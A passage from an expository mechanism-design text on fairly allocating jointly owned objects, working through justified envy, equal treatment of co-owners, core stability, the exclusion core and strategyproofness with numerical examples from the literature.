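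In this allocation, agent 2 envies agent 1, who has half of a where agent 2 has half of e. The envy is justified because agent 1 could swap allotments with agent 2 and still do better than its endowment. By agent 1's ranking, agent 2's allotment has running totals of 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, while agent 1's endowment has 0, 0, 1/2 and 1. This completes the proof for five agents. It extends to larger economies by adding agents who each own all of their favourite object.

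The next table compares this allocation with the outcome of controlled consuming.

| Agent | The allocation that EENE permits | Controlled consuming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of a, 1/2 of d | 1/4 of a, 3/4 of d |
| 2 | 1/2 of d, 1/2 of e | 1/4 of a, 1/4 of d, 1/2 of e |
| 3 | 1/2 of a, 1/2 of e | 1/2 of a, 1/2 of e |
| 4 | b | b |
| 5 | c | c |

Under controlled consuming, agents 1, 2 and 3 all start by eating a. The procedure must reserve half of a for agent 3, so agents 1 and 2 have to stop eating it once each has a quarter. Agent 1 then envies agent 3, who has the same endowment but gets twice as much of a, their shared favourite. This envy is unjustified because agent 1's allotment contains only a quarter of a unit of a and b combined, while agent 3 started with half a unit.

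In one passage of the 2010 version of their paper, Athanassoglou and Sethuraman say that controlled consuming also prevents envy between agents with equal endowments, but their own theorem rules this out. In the abstract of the published version (2011), they claim only that the procedure satisfies individual rationality, ordinal efficiency and no justified envy. They also switch agents 1 and 2 in the 2010 table of controlled-consuming allotments, which must be an error because the two would then gain by trading d for e.

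### Which allocation is fairer?

Athanassoglou and Sethuraman find it unclear which of the two allocations is fairer. The best case for the EENE allocation comes from the trades that produce it. Agents 1 and 3 each give half of b to agent 4, who gives c to agent 5, who gives half of a to each of agents 1 and 3. Agent 2 is not involved because it owns only d, which agents 3, 4 and 5 do not want. It trades only with agent 1, exchanging half of d for agent 1's half of e. Controlled consuming nevertheless gives agent 2 a quarter of a and reduces agent 1's share by the same amount.

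Agent 3 keeps its full half of a only because of its tastes. It ranks b second, so its half of b guarantees it half a unit of a and b combined. Agent 1 owns just as much b but ranks d above b, so d can satisfy agent 1's guarantee and it gets less of its favourite object.

On the other hand, neither agent 1 nor agent 2 started with any of a, and neither has a guarantee that only a can satisfy. If endowments are only minimum entitlements, it seems fair for agents 1 and 2 to share equally whatever agent 3 does not need.

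Agent 2's complaint is also stronger. In the EENE allocation, agent 1's allotment strictly dominates agent 2's by agent 2's ranking, so agent 2 would want to swap with agent 1 for any utilities consistent with that ranking. Under controlled consuming, neither agent 1's allotment nor agent 3's dominates the other by agent 1's ranking. Agent 1 would want to swap with agent 3 only if the gap in utility between a and d were more than twice the gap between d and e.

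No justified envy could be weakened to count envy only when the other agent's allotment strictly dominates the envious agent's own. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman note that their theorem still holds under this version, so the change would not avoid the conflict.

The choice depends on what people can do with their shares. If they may sell them, agent 1 has given something up for its half of a, and EENE is more convincing. If the shares only entitle them to a minimum, as with a place in a school lottery, agent 2 has the better case.

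### Justified envy when utilities are known

Echenique and colleagues adapt the no-justified-envy condition to settings where utilities are known. In their version, agent i has justified envy of agent j if i prefers j's allotment to its own and j would get at least its reservation utility from i's allotment. An agent's reservation utility is the minimum utility it must receive. This may be the utility of the agent's endowment or a level set by a policy, such as one that protects disadvantaged groups in school choice.

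An individually rational and efficient allocation without justified envy exists if all agents have the same favourite object and some individually rational allocation gives every agent some of every object. If agents have expected utilities, neither condition is needed as long as envy counts only when a swap would leave the envied agent strictly above its reservation utility.

The first result uses a market in which each agent's income is the middle one of three amounts:

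- a common income that is the same for everyone;
- the lowest cost of reaching the agent's reservation utility;
- the lowest cost of giving the agent all it could want.

An agent gets more than the common income only if it needs more to reach its reservation utility, and less only if a smaller income is enough to satisfy it completely. If agent i envies agent j, then i cannot afford j's allotment, so j has a higher income. Agent i is not fully satisfied, so it has at least the common income. Agent j therefore has more than the common income, which means its income is just enough to reach its reservation utility. Since i's allotment costs less than j's income, j would fall below its reservation utility with that allotment, so i's envy is unjustified.

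Echenique and colleagues choose a swap as the remedy because it is the simplest one a person with a complaint could propose. But they show that their results still hold if remedies can involve a chain of agents, in which each agent except the last envies the next and takes the next agent's allotment. The last agent takes the first agent's allotment, which must give it at least its reservation utility.

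Under individual rationality and no justified envy, agents with the same utilities and the same reservation utility must again end up equally well off. Agents with the same endowment but different utilities can still envy each other, as Echenique and colleagues show with an economy that has one copy of object a and two copies each of objects b and c.

| Agent | Utility of a, b, c | Endowment | Allotment |
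|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 2 | b | c |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | b | 1/2 of a, 1/2 of c |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 2, 3, 1 | 1/3 of a, 2/3 of c | 1/6 of a, 2/3 of b, 1/6 of c |

Agent 1 values its own allotment at 2 and agent 2's at 2.5, so it envies agent 2. Agent 2 values its endowment at 2 but agent 1's allotment at only 1, so the envy is unjustified. The two brought identical goods to the market, and agent 2 does better because it was less eager to part with them.

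Echenique and colleagues correctly point out that agent 1 could get some of a only at the expense of the others. But suppose agents 1 and 2 each receive half of a and half of c, and the other three each receive 2/3 of b and 1/3 of c. This allocation is also efficient, everyone still gets at least their reservation utility, and no agent envies another. Utility falls from 2.5 to about 2.33 for agents 3, 4 and 5, but their endowments are worth only about 1.33 to them. So the example shows that the no justified envy condition permits envy between equal owners even where the designer could have avoided it.

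Echenique, Miralles and Zhang (2023) assess envy by how much each agent's endowment contributes to a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Under their market procedure, one agent can envy another only if the envious agent's endowment contributes less. If identical endowments count as equal contributions, agents with identical endowments cannot envy each other.

### Envy that another allocation could remove

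Controlled consuming can also leave avoidable envy. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman give an example with four agents in which agent 4 receives a third of object a, the amount it owned, while agent 1 receives 7/12 of it. Both rank a first, so agent 4 envies agent 1. The envy is unjustified because agent 1 owned 16/18 of a unit of its three best objects combined, and agent 4's allotment contains only a third of a unit of them. Another individually rational and ordinally efficient allocation gives agents 1, 2 and 4 a third of a each and leaves no envy. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman leave open whether any individually rational and ordinally efficient procedure always finds an envy-free allocation when one exists.

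One of the paper's referees suggested a definition that would settle such cases. Under this definition, an allocation has no justified envy if it is envy-free, or if no individually rational allocation is envy-free. A designer could then accept envy only when individual rationality makes it unavoidable.

This definition can conflict with ordinal efficiency. In the five-agent economy, suppose agent 3 ranks the objects a, e, b instead of a, b, e. An individually rational allocation without envy now exists, and there is only one:

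| Agent | Ranking | Allotment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, d, b, e | 1/4 of a, 3/4 of d |
| 2 | a, e, d | 1/4 of a, 1/4 of d, 1/2 of e |
| 3 | a, e, b | 1/4 of a, 1/4 of b, 1/2 of e |
| 4 | b, c | 3/4 of b, 1/4 of c |
| 5 | c, a | 1/4 of a, 3/4 of c |

No other allocation works. Let x be agent 3's share of a. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all rank a first, so each gets x, and agent 5 gets the remaining 1 − 3x. Agent 5 must not have more of a than any of them, so x is at least 1/4. Agent 5 fills its allotment with 3x of c, which leaves 1 − 3x of c for agent 4, who fills its own allotment with 3x of b. At most 1 − 3x of b then remains for agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 agree on their two best objects, so they have equal shares of e, at most half each. Agent 3 therefore has at most x + 1/2 + (1 − 3x) in total, which reaches one unit only if x is at most 1/4. So x must be 1/4, and the other shares follow.

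But agents 3, 4 and 5 can all improve on this allocation. Agent 3 gives its quarter of b to agent 4, agent 4 gives a quarter of c to agent 5, and agent 5 gives a quarter of a to agent 3. The result is the allocation in the controlled-consuming column above, where agents 1 and 2 envy agent 3 for its larger share of a. The referee's definition therefore rules out the trade, even though the trade makes three agents better off and takes nothing from the other two.

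## Preventing groups from trading on their own

If a rule leaves out a trade that some owners want, they may arrange it themselves. Individual rationality ensures that no single owner loses by taking part, but two or more owners might still do better by pooling their shares and trading only with each other. The remaining owners may then not get what the rule assigned them, because those shares are no longer available. An allocation is in the core if no group can gain in this way.

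The core matters only where owners may trade their shares, as co-owners of houses can but entrants to a school lottery cannot.

With divisible goods, the core also ensures fairness in some economies, because an owner who does worse than an equal can offer the same shares to the same partners on slightly better terms. This argument fails in other economies.

### Equal treatment in the core with divisible goods

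Suppose Hugo, Ida and Jon each own 6 bottles of wine and 6 kilos of flour. Hugo and Ida get a utility of 2 from each bottle and 1 from each kilo. Jon gets 1 from each bottle and 2 from each kilo, so each of the three gets a utility of 18 from their own endowment.

| Trader | Receives | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 9 bottles, 0 kilos | 18 |
| Ida | 9 bottles, 1 kilo | 19 |
| Jon | 0 bottles, 17 kilos | 34 |

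Hugo and Ida own the same things and have the same tastes, but Ida gets an extra kilo. Hugo cannot find a group that would all gain by trading on their own. Even if Jon took all 12 kilos that he and Hugo own, he would need 10 of their 12 bottles to reach a utility of 34, which would leave Hugo with only 2 bottles. Hugo and Ida cannot both gain without Jon, because their endowments are worth 36 to them in total and they already get 37. The three together cannot all gain, because Jon has no wine left to trade. The allocation is therefore in the core.

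Now suppose there are two people like each of them, and each pair receives the allotment in the table. The two Hugos can leave with one of the Jons. These three own 18 bottles and 18 kilos, so each Hugo can have 9 bottles and 0.4 kilos, and Jon can have 17.2 kilos. All three gain, so the unequal allocation is no longer in the core.

Hüsseinov (1998), in *Equitable nature of core allocations in atomless economies*, traces this result to Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf, who proved in 1963 that agents with the same endowment and tastes get equally good bundles in the core of certain finite economies. These economies contain several agents of each type, in equal numbers. If agents of some type were not equally well off, the worst-off agent of each type could form a group. This group would be a miniature of the whole economy, so it could give each member the average bundle of their type. Agents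 who prefer averages to extremes would do at least as well as before, and some would do better.

As Hüsseinov reports, Jerry Green extended the result in 1972 to economies in which the numbers of agents of each type have a common divisor of at least 2. The economy with two Hugos, two Idas and two Jons qualifies because it has four wine lovers and two flour lovers, but the original economy, with two and one, does not. Green also proved that when the greatest common divisor is 1, equal treatment fails in the core for almost all endowments. Khan and Polemarchakis (1978) reached a similar conclusion in *Unequal Treatment in the Core* for an open and dense set of endowments. This means that a small change in endowments is enough to reach an economy with unequal treatment, and further small changes do not remove it.

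A designer can hardly rely on the numbers of agents having a common divisor, but this does not matter in very large markets. Hüsseinov proves that equal treatment holds in the core under weak conditions if there is a continuum of traders, each too small to affect the market.

Equal endowments do not prevent envy in the core either, as Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman showed in *Fairness and Envy* (1974). Hugo's envy of Ida is an example. If agents like averages, such envy requires at least three people. With two equal owners, the average of their allotments is the endowment, so an owner who preferred the other's allotment would also prefer the endowment to its own allotment.

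### Groups that trade shares

With shared ownership and only rankings to go by, the designer has to decide when a group counts as better off. Yu and Zhang use stochastic dominance. A group S of two or more agents can redistribute its endowments in any way p′ that satisfies

the sum of p′ᵢ over S = the sum of ωᵢ over S.

An individually rational allocation p is in the weak core if no group can find a p′ with p′ᵢ ≻ᵢ pᵢ for every member. It is in the strong core if no group can find a p′ with p′ᵢ ≽ᵢ pᵢ for every member and p′ⱼ ≻ⱼ pⱼ for at least one. The strong core is harder to satisfy because it also excludes allocations that a group can improve on for only some of its members, leaving the rest indifferent.

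In Shapley and Scarf's housing market, the strong core always contains exactly one allocation, the outcome of top trading cycles. Yu and Zhang prove that the strong core can be empty when ownership is shared. Their example has the same endowments as the four-owner economy but different rankings for agents 2 and 4.

| Agent | Endowment | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of o1, 1/2 of o3 | o2, o1, o4, o3 |
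| 2 | 1/2 of o1, 1/2 of o3 | o2, o1, o4, o3 |
| 3 | 1/2 of o2, 1/2 of o4 | o1, o2, o3, o4 |
| 4 | 1/2 of o2, 1/2 of o4 | o2, o1, o4, o3 |

1. Everyone still prefers o1 and o2 to o3 and o4, so individual rationality gives each agent half a unit from each pair.
2. Agent 4 already owns the best half units it could have, so it must keep its endowment.
3. If agents 1 and 3 exchange endowments, each gets the best allotment that individual rationality leaves possible. They can therefore weakly improve on any allocation that gives either of them anything else.
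4. The same is true of agents 2 and 3.
5. A strong-core allocation would have to give half of o2 to each of agents 1, 2 and 4. There is only one unit of o2, so no such allocation exists.

Agents 1 and 2 compete for the same trading partner, agent 3. If either gets less than the full exchange, that agent can offer agent 3 a deal that leaves agent 3 no worse off.

The weak core ignores such offers because agent 3 would not gain by accepting. Suppose agent 3 gets half of o1 and half of o3, agent 4 keeps its endowment, and agents 1 and 2 each get a quarter of every object. Agents 3 and 4 would gain nothing by leaving. Agents 1 and 2 own only o1 and o3, so they cannot help each other. The allocation is therefore in the weak core, and it satisfies both ETE and EENE.

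### Why the weak core always has room for ETE

Yu and Zhang prove that every economy has a weak-core allocation satisfying ETE. They start from their equilibria with slack, where agent i has income π·ωᵢ + α and may buy only allotments that satisfy individual rationality within a small error. The proof needs this error because Mas-Colell's theorem, which guarantees these equilibria, requires that an agent be allowed to buy something cheaper than its endowment. Since every share lies between 0 and 1, some sequence of the averaged allocations converges to a limit p\* as the error shrinks to zero, and p\* satisfies ETE and exact individual rationality.

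It remains to show that no group leaves p\*. Suppose that group S could leave with p′ and make every member strictly better off. Each member i would then have a higher expected utility from p′ᵢ than from p\*ᵢ, and also than from its allotment in any equilibrium close enough to the limit. The agent was allowed to buy p′ᵢ in that equilibrium, because p′ᵢ dominates p\*ᵢ and p\*ᵢ dominates the endowment. It did not buy p′ᵢ, so it must have been unable to afford it:

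π·p′ᵢ > π·ωᵢ + α ≥ π·ωᵢ.

Adding this up over the group shows that the allotments in p′ cost more than the group's endowments. But the two contain the same shares, so they must cost the same. This contradiction proves that no such group exists.

The argument does not extend to the strong core. A member who gains nothing from p′ may already have been able to afford it, so the first inequality can fail for that member. Agent 3 is such a member in the economy with the empty strong core.

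### Why EENE fails in the four-owner economy

In the original four-owner economy, agent 1 ranks the objects o2, o1, o4, o3, agent 3 ranks them o1, o2, o3, o4, and agents 2 and 4 both rank them o1, o2, o4, o3. Yu and Zhang prove that every weak-core allocation in this economy violates EENE.

Individual rationality reserves half of o1 for agent 2 and half of o4 for agent 4. EENE requires agents 1 and 2 to get equal shares of o4, so each gets at most 1/4 of it. Likewise, agents 3 and 4 must get equal shares of o1, so each gets at most 1/4 of it.

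Now suppose agents 1 and 3 leave and exchange everything they own.

| Agent | Running totals under individual rationality and EENE | Running totals after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 1/2, exactly 1/2, at most 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |
| 3 | at most 1/4, exactly 1/2, at most 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |

Both are strictly better off. The proof does not use ordinal efficiency, so allowing inefficient allocations does not solve the problem. Balanced trading produces the only individually rational and efficient allocation that satisfies EENE, and agents 1 and 3 reject it as well as all the less efficient ones.

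If the designer lets these two trade and the others keep their endowments, the result is in the weak core and is the only allocation in the strong core. The next table shows how each agent ranks its own allotment against its equal owner's.

| Agent | Allotment | Own totals | Equal owner's totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of o2, 1/2 of o4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 of o1, 1/2 of o3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1 |
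| 3 | 1/2 of o1, 1/2 of o3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 of o2, 1/2 of o4 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

Agent 2 envies agent 1, and agent 4 envies agent 3. Neither envied allotment dominates the envious agent's own, so whether agents 2 and 4 would want to swap depends on their utilities. Agent 2 would take agent 1's allotment if the gap between o4 and o3 matters more to it than the gap between o1 and o2. Agent 4 would take agent 3's allotment if the gap between o1 and o2 matters more to it. Agents 2 and 4 have the same ranking, so if they also had the same utilities, at most one of them would want to swap.

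A designer who insists on the weak core can at least reduce the number of agents who envy their equal owners. Suppose agent 1 gets half of o2 and half of o4, and agent 2 keeps its endowment. Agent 3 gets a quarter of o1, a quarter of o2 and half of o3, while agent 4 gets a quarter of o1, a quarter of o2 and half of o4. Then only agent 2 envies its equal owner. This allocation is also in the weak core, because agent 1 cannot gain by leaving, and the other three all rank o1 first but any group of two or three of them already receives more o1 than it owns. It is not in the strong core, because agent 1 could still exchange endowments with agent 3 as a favour.

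### What makes the pair leave

Agents 1 and 3 want to make both trades with each other, o1 for o2 and o3 for o4. Agent 2 wants only the second trade, and agent 4 wants only the first.

In the first trade, only agent 1 is willing to give up o1, which agents 3 and 4 both want. Agent 1 gets half of o2 whichever of them it trades with. In the second trade, only agent 3 is willing to give up o4, which agents 1 and 2 both want. Agent 3 gets half of o3 in either case. Agents 1 and 3 therefore each control a scarce object and do not care who receives it, so they can favour each other without making themselves worse off.

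EENE requires both to divide their scarce object equally between the two agents who want it. If there were only one of the trades, equal division would give no one a reason to leave, because the agent with the scarce object would gain nothing from choosing a different partner. With both trades, agents 1 and 3 can leave and favour each other. Compared with balanced trading, agent 1 then gains a quarter of o4, which agent 2 loses, and agent 3 gains a quarter of o1, which agent 4 loses.

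Agent 2 loses the second trade only because it has nothing else that it is willing to give up and that agent 3 wants. But agents 1 and 3 own what they exchange, and a designer who stops them is taking some of their gains from trade to benefit two agents who are not involved. If owners are free to sell, the designer may not be able to take those gains.

### How much depends on the definition of blocking

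Yu and Zhang's definition treats individuals and groups differently. A single agent leaves unless its allotment dominates its endowment, so it leaves even when neither dominates the other. A group leaves only if every member's new allotment strictly dominates the old one. Yu and Zhang justify the difference by pointing out that only groups have to coordinate.

One could instead let a group leave whenever the members' new allotments are not dominated by their old ones. This makes leaving easier and the core smaller, so EENE would still fail. But it also lets groups form for poor reasons. After agents 1 and 3 trade, agents 2 and 4 could leave and swap endowments, since neither allotment dominates the other under the ranking they share, even though one would gain exactly what the other lost if they had the same utilities.

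Changing the test for individuals has a larger effect. Suppose a single agent leaves only if its endowment strictly dominates its allotment, which is the standard that groups already face. The four-owner economy then has a stable allocation that satisfies EENE:

| Agent | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

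Agent 1 would join only a group that owns at least 2/3 of o2, so agents 3 and 4 would both have to belong to it. Together they need 2/3 of o1, but agent 1 owns only half, so agent 2 would have to join too. The group would then include everyone, and it could not improve on the allocation because the allocation is ordinally efficient. A group without agent 1 would need a third of o1 for each member but owns at most half a unit.

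This solution does not guarantee that agents 2, 3 and 4 will be at least as well off as if they had never traded. Agents 3 and 4 each owned half a unit of the two better objects and end up with a third of a unit, so they may be worse off, depending on their utilities. The conflict in this economy is therefore between EENE, stability against groups, and a guarantee that no individual loses by trading.

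The test for individuals also matters when everyone owns an equal share of everything. Basteck studied the core in this case, calling it the core from equal division, and Yu and Zhang note that he used a similar market argument to prove that it is never empty. They add that even the strong core is nonempty, which is correct if single agents leave only when their endowments strictly dominate their allotments. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's market with equal incomes, every agent can afford its endowment, and every agent who wants something more spends its whole income. A group that could weakly improve would therefore need more money than its endowments are worth, unless it included an agent who already has all of its favourite object. The group would then have to give that agent the whole object again, but no group short of everyone owns all of any object.

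Under individual rationality, however, the strong core can be empty even with equal splits. Suppose four agents each own a quarter of a, b, c and d.

| Agent | Ranking | Allotment under probabilistic serial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 1/2 of a, 1/3 of c, 1/6 of d |
| 2 | a, b, c, d | 1/2 of a, 1/3 of c, 1/6 of d |
| 3 | b, a, d, c | 1/2 of b, 1/2 of d |
| 4 | b, a, c, d | 1/2 of b, 1/3 of c, 1/6 of d |

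Individual rationality gives everyone exactly half a unit of a and b combined. Agents 1 and 3 together own half of every object. If they trade only with each other, agent 1 can have half of a and half of c, and agent 3 can have half of b and half of d. Neither could do better in any individually rational allocation. Agents 2 and 3 can do the same, so a strong-core allocation would have to give all of c to agents 1 and 2. That is impossible, because agent 4 ranks d last and owns only a quarter of it, so individual rationality guarantees agent 4 at least a quarter of c.

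The same economy has no envy-free allocation in the strong core under either test. Agents 1, 2 and 4 agree on their three best objects, so EENE limits each of them to a third of c. Agent 1 can always get half of c by leaving with agent 3, who loses nothing. This result for shares and rankings parallels what Feldman and Kirman found for divisible goods. Probabilistic serial does satisfy the weak core here, because agent 3 would not gain by leaving.

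### Finding a weak-core allocation

The existence proof does not give the designer a practical way to find a suitable allocation, because it relies on invented utilities and on the limit of a sequence of equilibria, each of which may be hard to compute. Yu and Zhang leave open whether any algorithm can use only endowments and rankings to find a weak-core allocation that satisfies equal treatment of equals.

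Balanced trading is not such an algorithm as it stands. It can produce the exchange between agents 1 and 3 only if the designer first has agent 3 supply all of the o2 that agent 1 receives and later has agent 1, rather than agent 2, supply o3 to agent 3. To make these choices, the designer would have to identify the pair in advance.

Even checking a proposed allocation takes work. A computer can quickly tell whether all the members of one group can gain by solving a linear programme, but 20 agents can form more than a million groups, and each additional agent doubles the number. The designer can check every group in a small economy. In a larger one, it may be enough to check groups of two or three, if bigger groups rarely manage to organise.

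### Prices in several currencies

When utilities are known, a more demanding form of stability is possible. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the rejective core, in which a group can include agents who have already accepted their allotments. Members who bring their endowments must strictly gain, and members who bring what the rule gave them must not lose. If nobody brings an endowment, at least one member must gain.

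In one example, agent 1 likes goods C and D equally and receives half of each. Agent 3 owns half of C and half of D, likes C best and has no use for D. The rule gives agent 3 half of C and half of a good it likes less than C. The allocation is in the weak core, but agent 3 can take back its endowment and trade its half of D for agent 1's half of C. Agent 3 then has a whole unit of C, and agent 1 is as happy as before.

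Ordinary prices cannot always produce an allocation in the rejective core. Braverman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three agents.

| Agent | Utility of A, B, C | Endowment | Allotment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 of A, 1/2 of B | 1/2 of A, 1/2 of B |
| 2 | 2, 1, slightly above 1 | 1/2 of A, 1/2 of B | 1/2 of A, 1/2 of C |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | C | 1/2 of B, 1/2 of C |

A must cost more than B, or agents 1 and 2 would each demand all of A. B must cost more than C, or agent 3 would demand all of B. Agents 1 and 2 have the same income, but agent 2 combines A with C, which is cheaper than B, so it can afford more than half of A. Agent 1 needs half of A, so demand for A exceeds supply. Redistributing unspent income does not help, because nobody has all they want, so nobody has income left over.

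The solution uses two currencies, where any amount of the first is worth an unlimited amount of the second. A costs 1 unit of the first currency, B costs 1 unit of the second, and C is free. Agents 1 and 2 each have half a unit of the first currency, which buys half of A, and both B and C are effectively free to them. Agent 3 has none of the first currency, so it cannot buy A. Agent 2 has no use for its second currency, so agent 3 receives half a unit of that currency as a dividend and buys half of B.

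Braverman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists, though it may need more than two currencies, and that it is always in the rejective core. They also prove a version of Debreu and Scarf's limit result, in which only these equilibrium allocations remain in the rejective core as the number of copies of each agent grows. However, they have to consider only allocations that treat all copies of an agent alike. Debreu and Scarf could derive equal treatment because their agents strictly prefer averages and always want more, and neither is true of people who want one object and judge lotteries by expected utility.

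Any such equilibrium also passes Yu and Zhang's test for groups, since a strictly dominant allotment always has a higher expected utility. It may fail their test for individuals, because it guarantees only that agents do not lose under the utilities they reported. It also does not guarantee equal budgets for agents with equal endowments. In another example, two agents each own a whole unit of the same good, but one receives a dividend of 1/2 and the other receives nothing. This difference is harmless because the second agent wants only a good that it could not buy with the dividend, but the definition does not rule out harmful cases. The designer also needs to know utilities, so the result does not answer Yu and Zhang's question about rankings.

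### Ownership as a right to exclude

The core assumes that a group can use only what it owns. In 2019, Ivan Balbuzanov and Maciej Kotowski proposed a different idea for indivisible objects, based on owners' right to exclude others. *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core in Mixed-Ownership Object Allocation* (Klaus, Chen and Triêu, 2026) develops the resulting concept, the exclusion core.

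They repeat an example in which agent 1 owns houses a and b, agents 2 and 3 own nothing, and everybody prefers a to b and b to no house. Agent 1 can use only one house and takes a. The weak core allows b to stay empty, because agent 1 is already content and agents 2 and 3 own nothing to trade. The strong core is empty, because whichever of agents 2 and 3 does not get b can ask agent 1 for it, and agent 1 has no reason to refuse.

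In the exclusion core, b goes to agent 2 or agent 3. Leaving b empty is unstable, since either of them could move in without harming anyone. Once agent 2 has moved in, agent 3 cannot evict agent 2 without agent 1's help, and agent 1 joins a group only if it strictly gains.

Owners can also exclude people indirectly. If agent 2 lives in agent 1's house and agent 3 lives in agent 2's house, agent 1 can make agent 2 evict agent 3 by threatening to evict agent 2. A group may therefore harm an outsider only if it owns the outsider's house or can force the outsider's eviction through a chain of such threats.

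Klaus and colleagues give a simple test for the case where each object either has a single owner or belongs to everyone. It is far quicker than checking every group. Starting from the proposed allocation, each agent points to its favourite object, and each privately owned object points to its owner. A public object points to whoever holds it, or to the agent with the highest priority if nobody does. Agents in a cycle take the objects they pointed to and leave, and the others repeat the process. The proposed allocation is in the exclusion core exactly when this procedure leaves it unchanged, whatever the order of priority.

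The test fails when some, but not all, of the agents own an object jointly. Suppose two sisters own a house, a stranger lives in it, and all three want that house and nothing else. The sisters can evict the stranger only if they act together and both gain. Only one of them can move in, so the other refuses, and the allocation that gives the stranger the house is in the exclusion core. In this model, co-owners control the house jointly and cannot divide its use. If each sister instead owned a half share, individual rationality would guarantee her half of the house, and the stranger would get none.

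Joint ownership can also prevent agents from reaching a stable outcome. When every object is either private or public, agents can get from any allocation to the exclusion core through a sequence of moves by blocking groups. But Klaus and colleagues describe an economy with five agents and three objects, two of which are jointly owned, where four unstable allocations form a loop because the only way to block each one leads to the next.

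The exclusion core does not ensure equal treatment by itself. In the two-house example, agents 2 and 3 are identical, but only one gets a house. The designer can draw the priority order at random, which gives them equal chances, and every draw still leads to an outcome in the exclusion core.

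## Getting agents to report preferences truthfully

All these rules depend on the rankings that agents report. The designer can test an allocation for ETE or EENE only against these reports, so an allocation that passes may fail under the true rankings if some agents misreport.

Under EENE, an agent who reports truthfully never envies an equal owner, even one who lied, because EENE compares their assignments using only the truthful agent's ranking. ETE does not guarantee this. In the earlier example where P and Q each own half of b and neither can get a, suppose both rank the objects a, c, b. If Q instead reports c, a, b, ETE no longer requires equal treatment, and a rule that satisfies only ETE may give Q all of the available c.

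### Two forms of strategyproofness

Let fᵢ(R) be the allotment that a rule gives agent i when i reports its true ranking, and let fᵢ(R′) be i's allotment when i reports a false ranking and the other agents' reports stay the same. Dominance always refers to i's true ranking.

- **Strategyproofness:** fᵢ(R) ≽ᵢ fᵢ(R′), for every agent, every false ranking and all possible reports by the others.
- **Weak strategyproofness:** fᵢ(R′) ≻ᵢ fᵢ(R) never holds.

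Strategyproofness and its weak form differ because dominance does not rank every pair of allotments. Under a strategyproof rule, telling the truth maximises an agent's expected utility whatever its utilities are. The weak form rules out only lies that would raise the agent's expected utility under all utilities consistent with its ranking.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that, for strict rankings, probabilistic serial satisfies the weak form but not the strong one. In one example, three agents own equal shares of everything and rank the objects a, b, c; a, c, b; and b, a, c. If agent 3 is honest, it gets 3/4 of b and 1/4 of c. If it reports a, b, c, all three agents start by eating a, and agent 3 ends up with 1/3 of a, 1/2 of b and 1/6 of c. Its share of b falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but its combined share of a and b rises from 3/4 to 5/6, so neither allotment dominates the other. If its utility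 is 1 for b, v for a and 0 for c, agent 3 gains by lying when v is above 3/4.

The lie also leaves gains from trade unused. Agent 3 now holds a third of a and agent 1 holds half of b, and each would rather have what the other holds.

### A lie that pays under all utilities

Controlled consuming, which reserves enough of each object to keep the outcome individually rational, fails even the weak form. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman show this with the same economy they use to illustrate the procedure. Agent 1 ranks the houses a, c, b but gains by reporting a, b, c.

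| Agent | True ranking | Owns of a, b, c | Receives if agent 1 is honest | Receives if agent 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | 0, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.505, 0, 0.495 | 0.99, 0, 0.01 |
| 2 | b, a, c | 0.99, 0, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
| 3 | b, a, c | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.005, 0.5, 0.495 | 0, 0.02, 0.98 |

The lie nearly doubles agent 1's share of its favourite house. Agent 1 owns 0.99 of b, so by pretending that b is its second choice, it is guaranteed a total of 0.99 from a and b. Agent 2 is already guaranteed 0.99 from the same two houses, and agent 3 is guaranteed 0.02. These guarantees use up both houses, so agent 3 can no longer improve on its 0.98 of c. Agents 1 and 2 then trade almost entirely with each other. Agent 2 also gains from the lie, and only agent 3 loses.

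Agent 1 needs to know something about the others' preferences before it tries this lie. If agent 2's favourite were a instead of b, agent 2 would keep its 0.99 of a, and the lie would leave agent 1 with at least 0.98 of b, its worst house. If agent 1 reported truthfully, it would get none of b, because both of the others would be willing to trade it c for b.

### Efficiency and the strong form

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that no rule satisfies ordinal efficiency, equal treatment of equals and strategyproofness when four or more agents have equal claims and strict rankings. *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (Donthu, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chun and Yun (2020) showed the conflict remains under a weaker condition than strategyproofness. This condition requires only that an agent's total probability of receiving one of its top objects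 stay the same if it reports those objects at the top in a different order.

Athanassoglou and Sethuraman prove that with four or more agents and strict rankings, no rule is individually rational, ordinally efficient and strategyproof, even if it may violate ETE and favour some agents over others. Their proof uses an economy in which each of four agents owns a quarter of every object.

The proof relies on the condition, isolated by Chun and Yun, that an agent cannot change its total of its k best objects by reordering them. If it could, the agent would gain from the change, or from its reverse, under some utilities. A slightly shortened version of the proof compares five lists of rankings, in all of which agents 2 and 3 rank the objects in the order a, b, c, d.

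| List | Agent 1 | Agent 4 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, d, a, c | a, b, c, d | Agent 1 gets no a, so one of the others gets at least 1/3 of it. Call that agent 4. |
| 2 | a, b, d, c | a, b, d, c | Agents 1 and 4 each get 1/4 of a, 1/4 of b and 1/2 of d. |
| 3 | b, a, d, c | a, d, b, c | Agent 1 gets no a and some amount s of b. |
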